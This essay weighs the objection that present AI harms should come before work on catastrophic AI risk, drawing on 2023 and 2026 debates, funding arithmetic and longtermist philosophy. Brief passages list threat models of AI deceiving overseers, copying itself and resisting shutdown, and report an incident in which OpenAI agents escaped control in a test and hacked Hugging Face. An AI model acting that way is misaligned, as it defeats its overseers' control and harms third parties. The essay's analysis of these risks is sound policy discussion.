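# "Solve Present Problems First": The Objection to Work on Long-Term AI Risk, Tested Against Past Funding Debates

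## What the objection says and what it assumes

The present-first objection is the claim that frontier work should wait, or get fewer resources, until society has met its urgent present needs. Frontier work is work whose benefits are distant or uncertain: exploration, basic research, or preventing a harm nobody has yet seen. People once raised this objection against the Apollo moon programme and large basic-science projects. Since 2023 critics have raised it against efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, and in the autumn of 2026 it was a common reply to a new wave of public alarm.

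Long-term AI risk is the risk of catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several ways this could happen. People could use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure. AI systems might also deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown, or begin improving AI faster than humans can follow. "Long-term" is the usual label, though it now fits badly, because many of those who worry about the risk expect it within years.

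Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in Scientific American, lists wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Fraud, job loss and war also belong on the list. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, a 2026 Jacobin interview with Robert Sparrow, argues that AI already directs weapons with minimal human oversight while the public debates doomsday.

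### The autumn of 2026 and the wave of 2023

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Such estimates were not new, but this one followed a serious security incident that summer. Futrelle recounted in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) that some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, planning the attack on message boards they had built for themselves. Futrelle concluded that people should be afraid and governments should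 regulate aggressively.

Other writers on the left concluded instead that warnings of catastrophe distract from the harm AI is already doing. Within about a week of Coxon's post, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were urging a slowdown. Lennard, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), found the timing suspicious because the executives began talking about the end of the world just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe when the havoc is already visible. In November the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who uses AI "for everything," told Mills, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), that there were a thousand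 other things to worry about, starting with jobs, and that these were already on their way.

A similar exchange had taken place in 2023. That March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial, quoted in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), that urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday "when AI poses risks today" and dismissed "fearmongering narratives" as unconstructive. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already asked people to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and to attend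 to today's problems instead. Discussion then faded, and in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published a piece titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Six months later the subject was widely discussed again, and critics gave the same reply as before.

### Four claims under one name

Critics use this objection to make at least four different claims, often in the same article, and each claim needs different evidence.

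One version of the objection is that work on long-term AI risk should wait. Taken strictly, this means that nothing goes to a second aim until the first is fully met. None of the critics in either wave quite says that. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan came close in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), where they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They noted that in May 2023 a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and they asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. If the company leaders who signed the statement on AI extinction risk thought so, they wrote, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. That was a fair challenge in 2023. It is slightly weaker now that Sam Altman of OpenAI, one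 of the signatories, has joined a call to slow down, although a slowdown falls far short of what the three demanded.

A milder claim is that the work should get less. Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, make this case most fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement. They say explicitly that research on extinction risk should not stop. They object to the phrase "global priority," which they think commits society to moving money and attention away from workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision-making. They compare the risk to that of asteroids. A large impact is a known threat to the species and has happened before, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing one because climate change and other problems seem more pressing. Richards and colleagues think rogue superintelligence also belongs on the "back burner."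 This claim is harder to answer than absolute priority because it requires only that an extra dollar do more good when spent on present problems than on long-term AI risk.

Most critics make the claim about attention, which is that talk of future catastrophe causes people to care less, or do less, about present harm. Economists would call this crowding out, a fall in money, staff or attention for one thing because of a rise for another. Mollick accepts that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" and objects only that the subject is pushing out every other. Hanna and Bender complain that research reports from corporate laboratories misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, adds a moral argument in an interview kept in Doug Belshaw's archive as *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says that low-wage workers, Black people, women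 and disabled people already live with the damage, and that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the harm to these groups does not matter until then. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes an academic version of the claim, describing the extinction thesis as mainly an "ideological distraction." Survey experiments have tested whether attention works this way.

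The final claim is that companies promote the fear for their own benefit. Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes this claim most plainly. Two days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, she told Goodman, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), that the companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A month later, in a conversation with Duran, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she linked the rhetoric to the coming stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defence contracts they want. Bender had made a related charge in May, in Tech Policy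 Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that the companies direct attention elsewhere so that people will overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The charge comes from more than one political camp. A reporter on Twin Cities PBS also attributed it to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump.

Several critics reject the motive claim or leave it aside. Lennard calls it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe, and argues only that the talk is convenient for them. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but he adopts the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's suggestion that such warnings may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not." Ball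 went further a few weeks later in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe their own myth. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also grants sincerity, but objects to the results of the warnings. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that every new alarm brings in more venture capital, so a decade of warnings has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful.

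The motive claim differs from the others because it could be true even if the work is worth doing. A firm that sells flood insurance profits from fear of floods, but its profit doesn't change the chance of a flood. Evidence of self-interest is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own products and to keep it away from drafting the law. Price and Connelly allow for this when they advise institutions to filter out attacks on a whistleblower's motives "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice." But evidence of self-interest cannot settle how likely a catastrophe is, and it is a weak argument against academics who have no shares to sell. Nor is it a reason to move money from AI safety research to, say, legal aid for people arrested on a false facial-recognition match, which would take an argument about resources.

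Many of the critics also believe that the risk is tiny or imaginary. Richards and colleagues call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely"; Marcus thinks nobody has explained how machines would kill every human; *Humanity in the Age of AI* finds no evidence in the record from 2023 to 2025 of the behaviour that the catastrophe scenarios require. That record ends before the Hugging Face attack, so it is weaker evidence now than when the paper came out. The belief that the risk is tiny is also a separate argument from the present-first objection. If the risk were close to zero, the work would be a waste even if there were no present harms. The present-first objection is interesting because it might hold even if the risk is real.

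### Five premises

Put as an argument about resources, the objection rests on five premises.

1. Frontier work and urgent needs draw on the same limited resource.
2. What society withholds from frontier work would reach the urgent need.
3. It would do more good there.
4. Frontier work can happen later at little loss.
5. Frontier work does not itself help with present needs.

Richards and colleagues argue that work on known harms and work on extinction risk compete for shared resources. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics have limited capacity, and funding has to go to some problems rather than others. Price and Connelly reply that people can worry about two things at once. Each side is right about some resources. Under a fixed budget, one programme can grow only if another shrinks, but a private donor who cares about only one cause, or a researcher whose skills fit only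 one field, does not face this trade-off. Richards and colleagues also claim that putting extinction first may weaken the response to known harms, while attention to known harms does not weaken the response to extinction risk. They do not explain why limited attention would have this effect in only one direction.

The second premise gets the least defence. Economists define the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its best other use. A dollar for AI safety research has an opportunity cost if the best alternative is, for instance, an audit of the software that screens job applicants. But a dollar withheld from safety research may not go to its best alternative use. Pass-through is the share of a withheld resource that reaches the urgent need, and it can be anything from all of it to none. Even proof that frontier work took money from present needs would not show that cutting it sends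 the money back. Lennard remarks that the people who gain from the AI boom and those who gain from investment in AI safety are likely to be the same. If so, a cut in safety spending might leave the money with them.

The critics have a stronger case on the third premise. Present harms are documented, people are suffering from them today, and researchers have proposed remedies. Marcus adds that those who warn of extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem." This is a serious complaint, but it concerns average value, the total good done divided by the total spent. A decision about the next dollar depends on marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or effort does. The two can differ, because a field that has spent a billion dollars badly may still have one excellent project waiting for funds, while a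 worthy cause may already have funded its best projects.

Gebru recalled a 2015 exchange in which she and Elon Musk disagreed about this premise. She asked him whether climate change was not the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Musk was comparing how bad the worst cases would be, but their probability matters too. Richards and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They are right about infinite badness, but the problem does not arise when the badness is finite, and an estimate above 10% within a decade, if anyone can support it, is not a negligible probability.

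Richards and colleagues support the fourth premise with what they call checkpoints. To do without people, a superintelligent AI would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, or control of weapons of mass destruction. Humans would have to build all of that first, and they would see it coming, so they argue that the work can wait until a checkpoint approaches. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that the world will get another warning as clear before it is too late, in a passage that Futrelle quotes. How much is lost by doing the work later instead of now depends heavily on when dangerous systems arrive, and forecasts of that date differ by decades.

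The objection's most careful defenders do not hold the last premise. Richards and colleagues expect some research on extinction risk to bring immediate benefits, and they name work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour. Help of this kind, which frontier work gives to present needs through knowledge, tools or trained people, is an indirect benefit. They also think that work on present problems may prevent the catastrophe they consider improbable. Brauner and Chan reach that conclusion too in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, though they start from a concern about doomsday risks. The more the two kinds of work overlap, the less a funder gives up by choosing one over the other.

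### When withholding a dollar helps

The premises do not simply stand or fall. Each can be partly true, and a little arithmetic shows how much truth the objection needs.

Suppose a funder withholds one dollar from frontier work. Let *t* be the pass-through, between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the good that a dollar does for the urgent need, and *f* the good that the same dollar does in frontier work, including indirect benefits and the cost of delay. Both are marginal values, and they have to be in the same unit, whether lives saved or years of healthy life. The urgent need gains *t* × *p*. The frontier side loses *f*. Withholding the dollar therefore helps only if

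*t* × *p* > *f*, which is the same as *t* > *f* / *p*.

To illustrate with numbers that strongly favor the critic, suppose a dollar does three times as much for the urgent need as it does in frontier work, so that *p* = 3 and *f* = 1.

| Pass-through (*t*) | Gain to the urgent need (*t* × *p*) | Loss to frontier work (*f*) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
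| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |

If a dollar does three times as much good when spent on the urgent need as on frontier work, withholding it from frontier work is clearly right when all of it reaches the urgent need. Withholding breaks even when a third of the money gets there and does net harm when only a tenth does. The case for withholding therefore depends on roughly how much would arrive, which neither side can establish just by showing that present needs matter more or that some of the money would go elsewhere.

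The first two premises, about the shared resource and where it goes, determine *t*. The third compares *p* with *f*. The premises about delay and indirect benefits both affect *f*, and delay can change the answer a great deal. If the funder cancels the frontier work for good, *f* is its full marginal value. If the funder only postpones it, *f* shrinks to the value lost through the delay, including any indirect benefits forfeited. If that loss is 0.2 instead of 1, the break-even value of *t* falls to one fifteenth, and withholding the money does more good than harm even when only ten cents in the dollar reach the urgent need. This assumes that somebody funds the frontier work later without taking the money back from the urgent need. A critic who asks for a short wait can therefore have a better case than one who asks for a permanent cut, provided the wait does little harm.

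The test assigns no value to the part of the dollar that never reaches the urgent need. This is a little unfair to the objection, because that money still goes to something else, such as a tax cut, another programme or a shareholder. If the remainder does good worth *r* per dollar, the condition becomes *t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × *r* > *f*. With *r* = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, break-even drops from one third to one fifth. The same reasoning applies to a researcher's working hours, a legislature's time or the public's attention, but each has its own pass-through. A government can vote to move money between programmes, but it cannot move a specialist's training that way, and only evidence can show whether a reader who stops worrying about extinction will start worrying about wrongful arrests.

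## Must urgent needs come first?

Even if every dollar withheld from frontier work reached people in urgent need, the objection would still depend on its third premise, that the dollar does more good there. People who defend this premise often confuse absolute priority with weighting. Under absolute priority, frontier work gets no money until urgent needs are met. A funder who uses weighting counts an urgent need for more than a distant one, perhaps far more, but still compares what the next dollar would do for each. Someone who thinks hunger matters a hundred times as much as astronomy can still reject absolute priority.

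### Waiting until present problems are solved

If urgent needs have absolute priority, work on long-term AI risk may never begin. *Our Certain Fate* (Maynard 1998), a work on rationing in health care, quotes a common account of the central economic problem, in which people's "virtually limitless desires for goods and services" meet a scarcity of labour, machinery and raw materials. Needs grow too, though a critic can fairly distinguish them from desires. Patients who survive one disease live long enough to get another, and each new treatment creates a group of people who need it and cannot get it. The list of present AI harms also keeps growing. Few people had heard of deepfake pornography ten years ago, and anyone who drew up a complete list today would have to add to it next year. If long-term work has to wait until every harm on the list is solved, it will never start, so critics who don't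 intend that have to say how much progress would be enough.

In *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, the bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014) argue that giving urgent needs absolute priority is also unfair when an institution, such as a public health service, owes something to all its members. A very costly rescue can use up money that would have brought smaller benefits to many other people, who also have a claim on the service. Governments already act on this when they fund schools with money that hospitals could use to save more lives. Nancy Jecker of the University of Washington, as reported by BioEdge, holds that society pays to rescue needy patients but refuses to give rescue full priority because it would have to give up too much else.

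A workable version of the rule would replace "solved" with a defined minimum for everyone, such as enough food, basic vaccinations and a legal remedy for wrongful arrest. If the minimum costs 60 out of a government's budget of 100, other aims compete for the remaining 40. Anybody can check whether the government has met this condition. The minimum needs some limit on cost, because reaching the last few people can cost more than reaching all the rest, and a rule without exceptions would again give urgent needs absolute priority. The budget also has to be large enough to pay for the minimum. No single foundation could fund a minimum for the whole world, so a foundation that adopted the rule would never fund anything else.

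### Dividing a budget of 100

Weighting has no stopping point, so the question becomes how much each aim should get. Let *x* be the amount spent on an urgent need and *y* the amount spent on frontier work, with *x* + *y* = 100. Suppose the total benefit is

*a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights and ln is the natural logarithm, a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly. Going from 1 to 2 adds as much benefit as going from 50 to 100. The next unit of money does *a*/*x* of good for the urgent need and *b*/*y* in frontier work. In the best split these two are equal, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a unit from one to the other. Setting *a*/*x* = *b*/*y* gives frontier work a share of *b*/(*a* + *b*).

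Giving the urgent need more weight shrinks the share for frontier work but never removes it. If the urgent need has nine times the weight, frontier work should get 10 out of 100, and at 99 to 1 it should still get 1.

That result comes from the choice of curve, so it does not refute the critic who wants to spend nothing. As *y* approaches zero, *b*/*y* grows without limit, which makes the first cent of frontier spending enormously valuable whatever it buys. The curve also makes spending nothing infinitely bad, which repeats the mistake that Richards and colleagues found in Pascal's-wager arguments about extinction. A more realistic curve for frontier work is *b* ln(1 + *y*/*k*), which gives no benefit at zero spending and initially rises at the rate *b*/*k*. For a given *b*, the first units of money achieve less when *k* is larger.

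Frontier work should get nothing if its first unit would do no more good than the last unit spent on the urgent need, which is the case when *b*/*k* is at most *a*/100. Otherwise, it should get (100*b* − *ak*)/(*a* + *b*) units. With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the hundredth unit spent on the urgent need adds 0.09 to the total good, and the best split depends on *k*.

| *k* | Good done by the first unit of frontier work | Best amount for frontier work |
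|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, so whether frontier work should get nine per cent of the budget or none depends on what the first money spent on that work would achieve, as well as on how much more the urgent need matters.

Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose a telescope for finding asteroids costs 20 and is useless half-built. With the same weight of 9 on the urgent need, taking 20 away from that need loses 9 × ln(100/80), or about 2.0. The funder should pay for the whole telescope if it is worth more than 2.0, and for none of it if it is worth less. Giving it 10 as a compromise loses about 0.95 and gains nothing. Work on AI risk includes some projects that can start small and others that can't. One researcher can start testing a model for deceptive behaviour, but an international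 system for checking that countries have paused their training runs would probably do little until most countries with large data centres had joined.

### Why the present might weigh more

There can be good moral reasons to give urgent needs great weight. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered one in *Preference and urgency* (1975), where he argued that people judge the strength of a claim by an objective standard, not by how much the claimant wants the thing. Someone might give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim on others for help with the monument is still weaker than a claim for help getting enough to eat. Bruenig (2013) quotes the passage to dispute it in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*. Scanlon admitted that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. Still, most people share the judgement,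 and it counts heavily against frontier projects that serve curiosity or national pride.

The claim that urgent needs come first counts for much less against preventing a catastrophe. Urgency in Scanlon's sense depends on what a person stands to lose, and someone who dies in ten years loses their life just as someone who dies today does. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan used the word in a different sense when they asked whether extinction from AI was urgent, meaning imminent.

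The duty to rescue seems to favour the present more directly. In the usual example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond has a duty to wade in, even if they get their clothes wet or are late for work. Rulli and Millum suspect that the duty is more demanding than many bioethicists allow. Many people think, for instance, that a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train if that would save a child on the tracks. They worry about where the duty ends. A researcher in Africa who gives malaria drugs to the participants in an unrelated trial could treat their neighbours just as cheaply, or send money to sick children in another country. If all of these are rescues, the duty covers most of the world's poor, and there is no obvious reason to exclude people whom a future disaster would kill.

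One way to limit the duty to meet urgent needs first is to restrict it to cases where a particular person is in danger. Albert Jonsen (1986), in *Bentham in a box*, called the impulse to save such a person the "rule of rescue." He was writing about health planners who tried to calculate the costs and effects of new medical technology in the manner of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. *The rule of rescue* (2003) defines Jonsen's term as the imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals who face avoidable death. The impulse has considerable political force. In 1987 a seven-year-old boy in Oregon, Coby Howard, died of leukaemia after the state's health programme for the poor refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Television covered the case widely and the outrage led to a reform, but the legislature still chose to extend basic care to more people instead of paying for costly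 procedures for a few.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same impulse in 1968, in a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein's *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997) quotes at length. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, he wrote, many strangers will mail in coins. If a report warns that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few people will send money. Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and the lives lost to worse hospitals statistical lives. Jenni and Loewenstein's own example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations.

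Researchers disagree about whether this preference is a moral insight or a bias. Jenni and Loewenstein considered four possible causes of the effect. An identified victim is more vivid, is more certain to die without help, makes up the whole group at risk, and is already in danger when others decide whether to act. In two studies, they asked people to judge accident scenarios that varied in these respects, and found that the proportion of the group that could be saved mattered most. They doubt that this can justify a general policy, because a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everyone. A policy based on vividness would be worse, since aid would then depend on media coverage. Some philosophers defend the preference. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Allan Gibbard's view that it is immoral not to act when identifiable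 lives can be saved. Hope, a professor of medical ethics at Oxford, examined six reasons for favouring identifiable people and rejected all of them, and Rulli and Millum also find the rule of rescue indefensible.

Even a valid rule of rescue would not separate present AI harms from future ones. The victims of an AI catastrophe are statistical, because nobody can name them in advance, but so are many present victims. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software usually never finds out why, and the extra deaths in Schelling's hospitals happen in the present. The rule favours the man whose wrongful arrest made the newspapers over all of these people.

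Two other arguments for putting present problems first are stronger. The first is that the evidence is better. Insecticide-treated nets protect people from malaria while they sleep, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that distributing them saves a life for roughly $4,000. If the nets stopped working, donors could find out and spend the money elsewhere. Nobody can yet count the catastrophes that AI safety research has prevented. This is a strong reason to prefer bednets, but a critic who wants the money for audits of hiring software needs separate evidence that audits work.

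The other argument is about justice. When police arrest someone on a false facial-recognition match, that person has a claim against the police, and perhaps against the company that sold the software. The claim does not depend on whether compensation is the best use of the money, just as a debtor cannot refuse to pay because a charity would spend the money better. So an AI company that has harmed people cannot meet their claims by funding research on extinction. This is the strongest form of Meredith Whittaker's complaint, which concerns the groups who already live with the damage. But the claim is only against whoever did the wrong or had a duty to prevent it. The person arrested has first call on the police budget, but no special claim on a foundation that had no part in the arrest. Governments have wider obligations, because their failures create many of the emergencies that others must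 deal with. Rulli and Millum point to Indian states where children miss life-saving vaccinations, and expect that many rescue cases would disappear if institutions worked properly.

### The number of people still to come

The opposing argument starts from how many people might live in the future. Bostrom (2003) argued that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, lowering existential risk (the risk of events that threaten humanity's entire future) by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four." In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that many theories of value imply an enormous benefit from even fairly small reductions in this risk.

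Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is their name for the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin perhaps a century from now. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. This figure is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance that humanity settles the galaxy can account for nearly all of it. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they also use 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth.

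They then estimate how many lives $100 would save. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The billion therefore lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ people, that is a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100. They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics, and compare all three with bednets, for which they count only the lives saved in the near future.

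| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10²⁴ people are to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety work | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Every long-term option beats bednets with the two larger populations. With the restricted one, only AI safety work does, while bednets beat asteroid work easily and pandemic work narrowly. A funder who wants to avoid speculation about space settlement therefore has to rely on the AI estimate, for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence." They chose 0.1% as a cautious figure below the 1–10% that experts tend to give, and the 1% is their own judgement. If both figures were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives and bednets would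 win. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious.

Greaves and MacAskill treat another objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Suppose a funder can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but if the funder takes it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved in their place. Greaves and MacAskill reply that any consistent theory that rejects all such gambles has odd results of its own, because at some point a tiny drop in probability must outweigh any increase in the number of people saved. They also deny that the odds in their own case, one in 100,000, are so extreme. That is ten times the risk of death from driving 500 miles, and people wear seat belts for that.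 This second reply works better for governments than for individuals, because a donor who gave $10,000 towards the $1 billion would change the risk by about one in ten billion.

It may be impossible to influence the far future on purpose, because most effects fade and some well-meant efforts backfire. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit distant generations and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea that science would matter more. They answer that extinction is permanent, so lowering its probability has a lasting effect, and that research meant to make AI safer is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. That seems right for most technical research, but it is less clear for public warnings if Gary Marcus is correct that each new alarm brings more money to the companies building AI.

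The philosopher David Thorstad questions the AI risk itself. Many people who fear a takeover reason that power is useful for almost any goal, so an advanced AI will probably seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a forecast of catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity to get power, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show this. He also told the language model GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave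 sensible moral reasons. The bank example exposes a real gap in the argument, but the GPT-4o exchange is weaker evidence, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably also have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad adds that such doubts make poverty, global health, climate change and immediate AI harms relatively more attractive causes.

Thorstad has another argument, which works even if the risk is high. Riley Harris, summarizing Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, reports the surprising result that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. In a simple version, each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount. Humanity can then expect four more centuries' worth of value. If someone removed all of this century's risk and none of the later risk, the expectation would rise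 to five. That gain of one century is a great deal, but nowhere near 10²⁴ lives. If later centuries are worth steadily more than earlier ones, the gain in this example rises to five times the value of the first century. Longtermists can recover the huge numbers by arguing that the danger is concentrated in the present period and will then fall sharply. Somebody who thinks AI makes this century unusually dangerous still needs a reason to expect safety afterwards.

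Other critics accept the numbers but deny that they determine what anyone should do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when enough is at stake, and no serious moral constraint forbids it, people ought to choose one of the best options available. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that very high stakes make other moral reasons insignificant. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism faces a serious challenge from theories that don't add up small claims across many people. On such a theory, a large benefit to one child can outweigh a minute reduction in risk for each of a trillion others. This view resembles the rule of rescue but is easier to defend, because it depends on how much each person stands to gain, not on whether that person can be identified.

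Strict neutrality between present and future people also seems to imply, with a few fairly weak assumptions, that we should let people starve today, as Moller (2006) points out in *Should we let people starve*. If invested money grows faster than the cost of saving a life, a neutral donor would invest now and save more people later. Most people find this unacceptable, and a critic can fairly take that as a sign that present need has some extra weight.

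Longtermists have their own version of absolute priority. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers." The 2021 version only compares long-run and short-run effects, and allows that the available near-term benefits may be large. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) continues the debate with contributions from supporters and critics of the view.

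### Counting only people alive now

Much of this dispute matters less for AI than it first appears, because a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now. Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which we care about "making lives good but not about making good lives," as Elliott Thornley puts it in a summary of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The loss of future generations might not count as a harm on that view, but the deaths of eight billion living people would.

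Greaves and MacAskill's method also works for the eight billion people alive today. The number of lives saved per $100 is the chance of catastrophe, times the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent, times eight billion, divided by ten million.

| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Share of that risk removed by $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
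| 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 | about a third |
| 0.31% | 1% | 0.025 | equal |
| 5% | 1% | 0.4 | 16 times |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 32 times |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.008 | about a third |

On their cautious assumptions, a funder who cares only about living people should buy bednets. If the risk is above about a third of one per cent, and $1 billion would reduce it by a hundredth, the same funder should pay for AI safety work instead, still counting only living people. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would put AI far ahead. But the last row shows that the answer also depends on whether the money reduces the risk.

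The table favours AI work in several ways. A catastrophe late this century would fall mostly on people not yet born. Bednets save mainly young children, who have more years left than the average person. Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate in 2021, when they described the field as extremely neglected, so the next billion dollars probably achieves less than the first would have. Adjusting for all this could shrink the figures considerably, but they would have to shrink sixteenfold to reverse the result for a 5% risk.

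A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the low-wage workers and disabled people Whittaker speaks for, so critics cannot say that work to prevent it sacrifices living people for hypothetical ones. They can still think the risk is tiny or the research is useless.

### "There are worse problems"

People who argue for putting present problems first often say that other problems are worse. This is a fallacy when used as a reason to ignore a smaller problem, and is sometimes called the fallacy of relative privation. The size of a problem does not determine how much good the next dollar spent on it will do. Heart disease kills far more people than snakebite, but a hospital that has run out of antivenom should buy antivenom.

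The same words can also make a fair point about opportunity cost. If a foundation has one grant left and two applicants, a critic is right to tell it that the other project would save more lives. To make this point, the critic has to identify a resource that both problems need and a better available use for it, and show that enough of it would go to that use to pass the pass-through test. Ethan Mollick did none of this for money when he remarked that there are a thousand other things to worry about, but he was talking about attention, for which the problems may really compete.

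Richards and colleagues use asteroids as an example of a threat that should be a low priority, but a threat's priority can change. In 1996 NASA began a survey of objects near Earth, and by 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre across. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, each $100 of that saved 0.05 lives, twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. Finding the remaining asteroids over ten kilometres across could cost a further $1.2 billion, and each $100 of that would save 0.00003 lives, about one eight-hundredth of what bednets achieve. Asteroids are a low priority today partly because astronomers have already done the cheapest and most useful work. There were worse problems in 1996 too, but for anyone who counts future generations, it would have been bad advice to put those problems first. A funder who counted only living people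 would have done much better with bednets even then.

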